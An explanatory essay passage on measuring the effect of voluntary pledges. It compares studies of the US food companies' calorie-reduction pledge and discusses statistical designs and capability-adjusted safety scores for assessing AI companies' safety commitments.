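The American food manufacturers' promise to sell a trillion fewer calories had a much better evaluation plan than any AI pledge. The Robert Wood Johnson Foundation, a health charity, agreed to pay for an independent study. In *Food Companies’ Calorie-Reduction Pledges to Improve U.S. Diet*, Slining, Ng and Popkin (2012) set out the baseline and methods before the first results. They used commercial records of barcodes scanned in shops and homes, so they did not have to rely on the companies' own sales data.

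The baseline paper also showed that the promised cut was modest. The 16 companies sold about 67 trillion calories in 2007. Their final target was to sell 1.5 trillion fewer by 2015, a cut of 2.2 per cent, and their interim target for 2012 was a cut of about 1.5 per cent.

The companies easily beat their target. Ng, Slining and Popkin (2014), in *The Healthy Weight Commitment Foundation Pledge*, found that they sold 6.4 trillion fewer calories in 2012 than in 2007, a fall of 10.6 per cent. Adjusted for population growth, the fall was 78 calories per person per day, compared with 11 for other national brands. A difference-in-differences estimate of the pledge's effect would therefore be 67 calories per person per day.

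These figures imply a 2007 total of about 60 trillion calories (6.4 ÷ 0.106), about 7 trillion less than the baseline paper's figure. The later study presumably counted sales differently. The gap between the two baselines is larger than the reported reduction, so combining one paper's starting figure with the other's final figure would give a meaningless result.

Correcting for earlier trends reversed the conclusion. Ng and Popkin (2014), in *The Healthy Weight Commitment Foundation Pledge*, a companion paper with the same main title, studied purchases by households with children since 2000. The calories they bought in packaged food were already falling before 2008. Ng and Popkin projected that earlier trend forward, adjusting for the recession, food prices and population changes. Calories bought from the 16 companies fell less than projected, and calories bought from other brands fell more.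 Had the companies kept to their earlier trend, each person would have bought 42 fewer calories a day from them in 2012.

One cannot subtract this 42 from the earlier 67, because one study covers sales to everybody and the other covers purchases by households with children. But it is clear enough that the companies did several times what they had promised while improving more slowly than their own record predicted.

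The researchers' university gave a more favorable account. In UNC Gillings School's *Study shows food and beverage companies exceed caloric cut pledge*, Popkin reported that families with children bought 101 fewer packaged calories per person per day in 2012 than in 2007, after controlling for the recession and other major economic changes. This is consistent with the companion paper, but the figure covers all packaged goods and does not show whether purchases were already falling.

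The unfavourable result has weaknesses too. Calories cannot keep falling forever, and the manufacturers may have already made the easiest changes by 2008. The food review also observes that the analysis treats 2008 as the start of the pledge period, although the companies launched the initiative in October 2009 and made a formal agreement in May 2010. If purchases fell more slowly in 2008 and early 2009, the pledge can hardly have caused the slowdown. The pledge could also have caused part of the surprisingly large fall for other brands, if their manufacturers felt they had to keep up.

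### Why the same methods are harder to use on AI companies

Researchers studying 33/50 had thousands of companies to compare, whereas the White House accord of 2026 has six signatories. The best comparison group is probably Microsoft and Amazon, which did not sign but sell similar products and are subject to the same main laws. Both had signed earlier pledges, so the comparison would estimate only what the accord added.

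Suppose all six signatories improve more than the two companies that stayed out. If the accord had no effect, and any two of the eight were equally likely to be the ones that stayed out, the probability of this result would be one in 28, or about 3.6 per cent, because there are 28 ways to choose two companies from eight. No result could be stronger on this test. If only one suitable company had stayed out, the lowest possible probability would be one in seven, or 14 per cent, and chance would be a reasonable explanation for even the strongest result.

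An assessor could enlarge the comparison group by adding Chinese or European developers, but these companies face different laws and customers, so including them would make the parallel-trends assumption harder to defend.

Non-signatories may also copy signatories, which makes a successful pledge look weaker than it is. Suppose that in the two-year example, 5 of the non-signatories' 20 points came from imitating practices that the signatories had adopted because of the pledge. Without the pledge, the non-signatories would have gained 15 points. The first difference-in-differences estimate should then have been 30 − 15 = 15 instead of 10, and the pledge would also deserve credit for the non-signatories' 5 points. Copying is likely in AI because there are few developers, they publish their safety frameworks, and staff move between them.

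### Safety scores that rise with general ability

AI models improve quickly at almost everything, including tests designed to measure safety. A company can therefore report a better safety score after signing a pledge even if it did no extra safety work. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) examined how common this is.

Researchers collected the results of dozens of language models on several tests of general knowledge and reasoning. They used a statistical technique called principal component analysis to condense these results into a single capability score for each model. Scores on many safety benchmarks closely followed this capability score, and many also tracked the amount of computing power used in training. The researchers use the term "safetywashing" for presenting capability gains as progress on safety.

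An assessor can use the same relationship as a correction:

corrected gain = gain in safety score − (slope × gain in capability score)

The slope is the number of safety points that usually come with one extra point of capability, estimated from other models. Suppose a company's safety score rises from 60 to 75 while its capability score rises by 20 points, and the slope is 0.6. Greater capability accounts for 0.6 × 20 = 12 of the 15 points, leaving 3 that it does not explain.

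Some safety scores get worse as models become more capable, for example because the models tend to know more that could help someone make a weapon. If the slope is −0.5 and capability rises by 20 points, the expected drop in the safety score is 10 points. A company that kept the score level has a corrected gain of 10 points, although a raw comparison would show no gain.

The correction assumes that safety work does not itself raise the capability score, which is doubtful for some methods. Training a model to follow instructions, for instance, can make it both safer and more useful, and subtracting the capability gain then removes part of the benefit the assessor wanted to measure. The correction also changes only how much credit a company gets for its safety work, not how dangerous its model is. If a model gives fewer wrong answers because it is more capable, its users still benefit.

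Most pledged practices, such as outside testing or protecting model weights, are things a company does, and they do not happen automatically when its models get smarter. For these practices, the company's growth is a more likely source of error than improvements in its models. A developer that triples its staff will probably hire more testers, with or without a pledge.

### Designs that remain possible

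Companies that sign later can serve as a comparison group until they sign. The White House commitments allow only a limited comparison of this kind, although they came in three rounds. The second round, of eight companies, signed in September 2023, less than two months after the first seven. After that, the only future signatory left was Apple, which signed in July 2024. The known gap in scores between early and late signatories can't replace a before-and-after comparison, because Wang and colleagues scored each company only once.

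If the rounds are further apart, an assessor should avoid treating early signatories as an unaffected comparison group for late ones. Suppose a pledge is still adding 5 points a year at early signatories and adds 5 points in the first year at a new one. Subtracting one gain from the other gives an effect of zero, although the pledge is working at both.

A government could design its invitations to allow a better comparison. The EPA invited companies to join 33/50 in stages, starting with the 600 largest polluters, so the companies invited later already differed from those invited first. If officials instead drew lots to decide which eight of 16 AI companies to invite first, and waited a year before inviting the rest, the two groups would differ only by chance. The experiment would be small, and it would be politically awkward because governments like to have the best-known companies at the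 launch.

A synthetic control may help when studying a single company. It is a weighted average of non-signatories, chosen to follow the signatory's scores before the pledge. Suppose a company scored 20, 30 and 40 in the three years up to signing, while one non-signatory scored 10, 20 and 30 and another scored 30, 40 and 50. The average of the two non-signatories matches the signatory in all three years. If they score 46 and 70 two years later, their average is 58, so a signatory that scores 70 is 12 points ahead of its synthetic control.

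The method fails for the companies that people most want to judge. The weights are normally positive and add up to one, so the average cannot exceed the highest score in the comparison group. OpenAI had the highest score on the White House commitments, so no weighted average of other companies' scores could match it. An assessor would also need several years of dated scores for every company.

GAO's comparison of targeted and untargeted chemicals suggests a way to measure a pledge's effect without comparing companies. An assessor can compare practices that a company pledged with similar ones that it did not. The White House commitments, for example, cover watermarks in pictures and sound but not in text. If a signatory's work on picture watermarks sped up after July 2023 while its work on text watermarks continued as before, company-wide causes such as a larger budget would be a less likely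 explanation for the change. The comparison is imperfect because text is harder to watermark. A company might also move engineers from text to pictures because of the pledge, which would exaggerate the measured effect.

Dated internal records would improve all of these designs. A company that does not want to publish a list of its existing practices when it signs could give an auditor a sealed, time-stamped copy to open two years later.

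When the records are missing, an assessor can report a range instead of a single figure. In the two-year example, suppose nobody knows whether the signatories' earlier lead was 0 or 4 points a year, or whether the net contribution of old practices was 0 or 3 points. The lowest estimate is 10 − (2 × 4) − 3 = −1 and the highest is 10. If copying by non-signatories might have hidden up to 5 points, the range becomes −1 to 15. Sampling error would widen it further.

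A range like this is already possible for the Seoul commitments. Seven of the 16 original signatories published their first safety framework between the signing and December 2025. If the pledge discouraged nobody from publishing, and the three companies with earlier frameworks would have kept them anyway, the pledge added between zero and seven frameworks by December 2025. That would raise the share of signatories with a framework by 0 to 44 percentage points. The lower limit is higher for the end of February 2025. If the five companies that published just before the deadline would otherwise have waited at least a few more weeks, the pledge accounts for at least five of the frameworks in place then, even if all five would have published by the end of the year.
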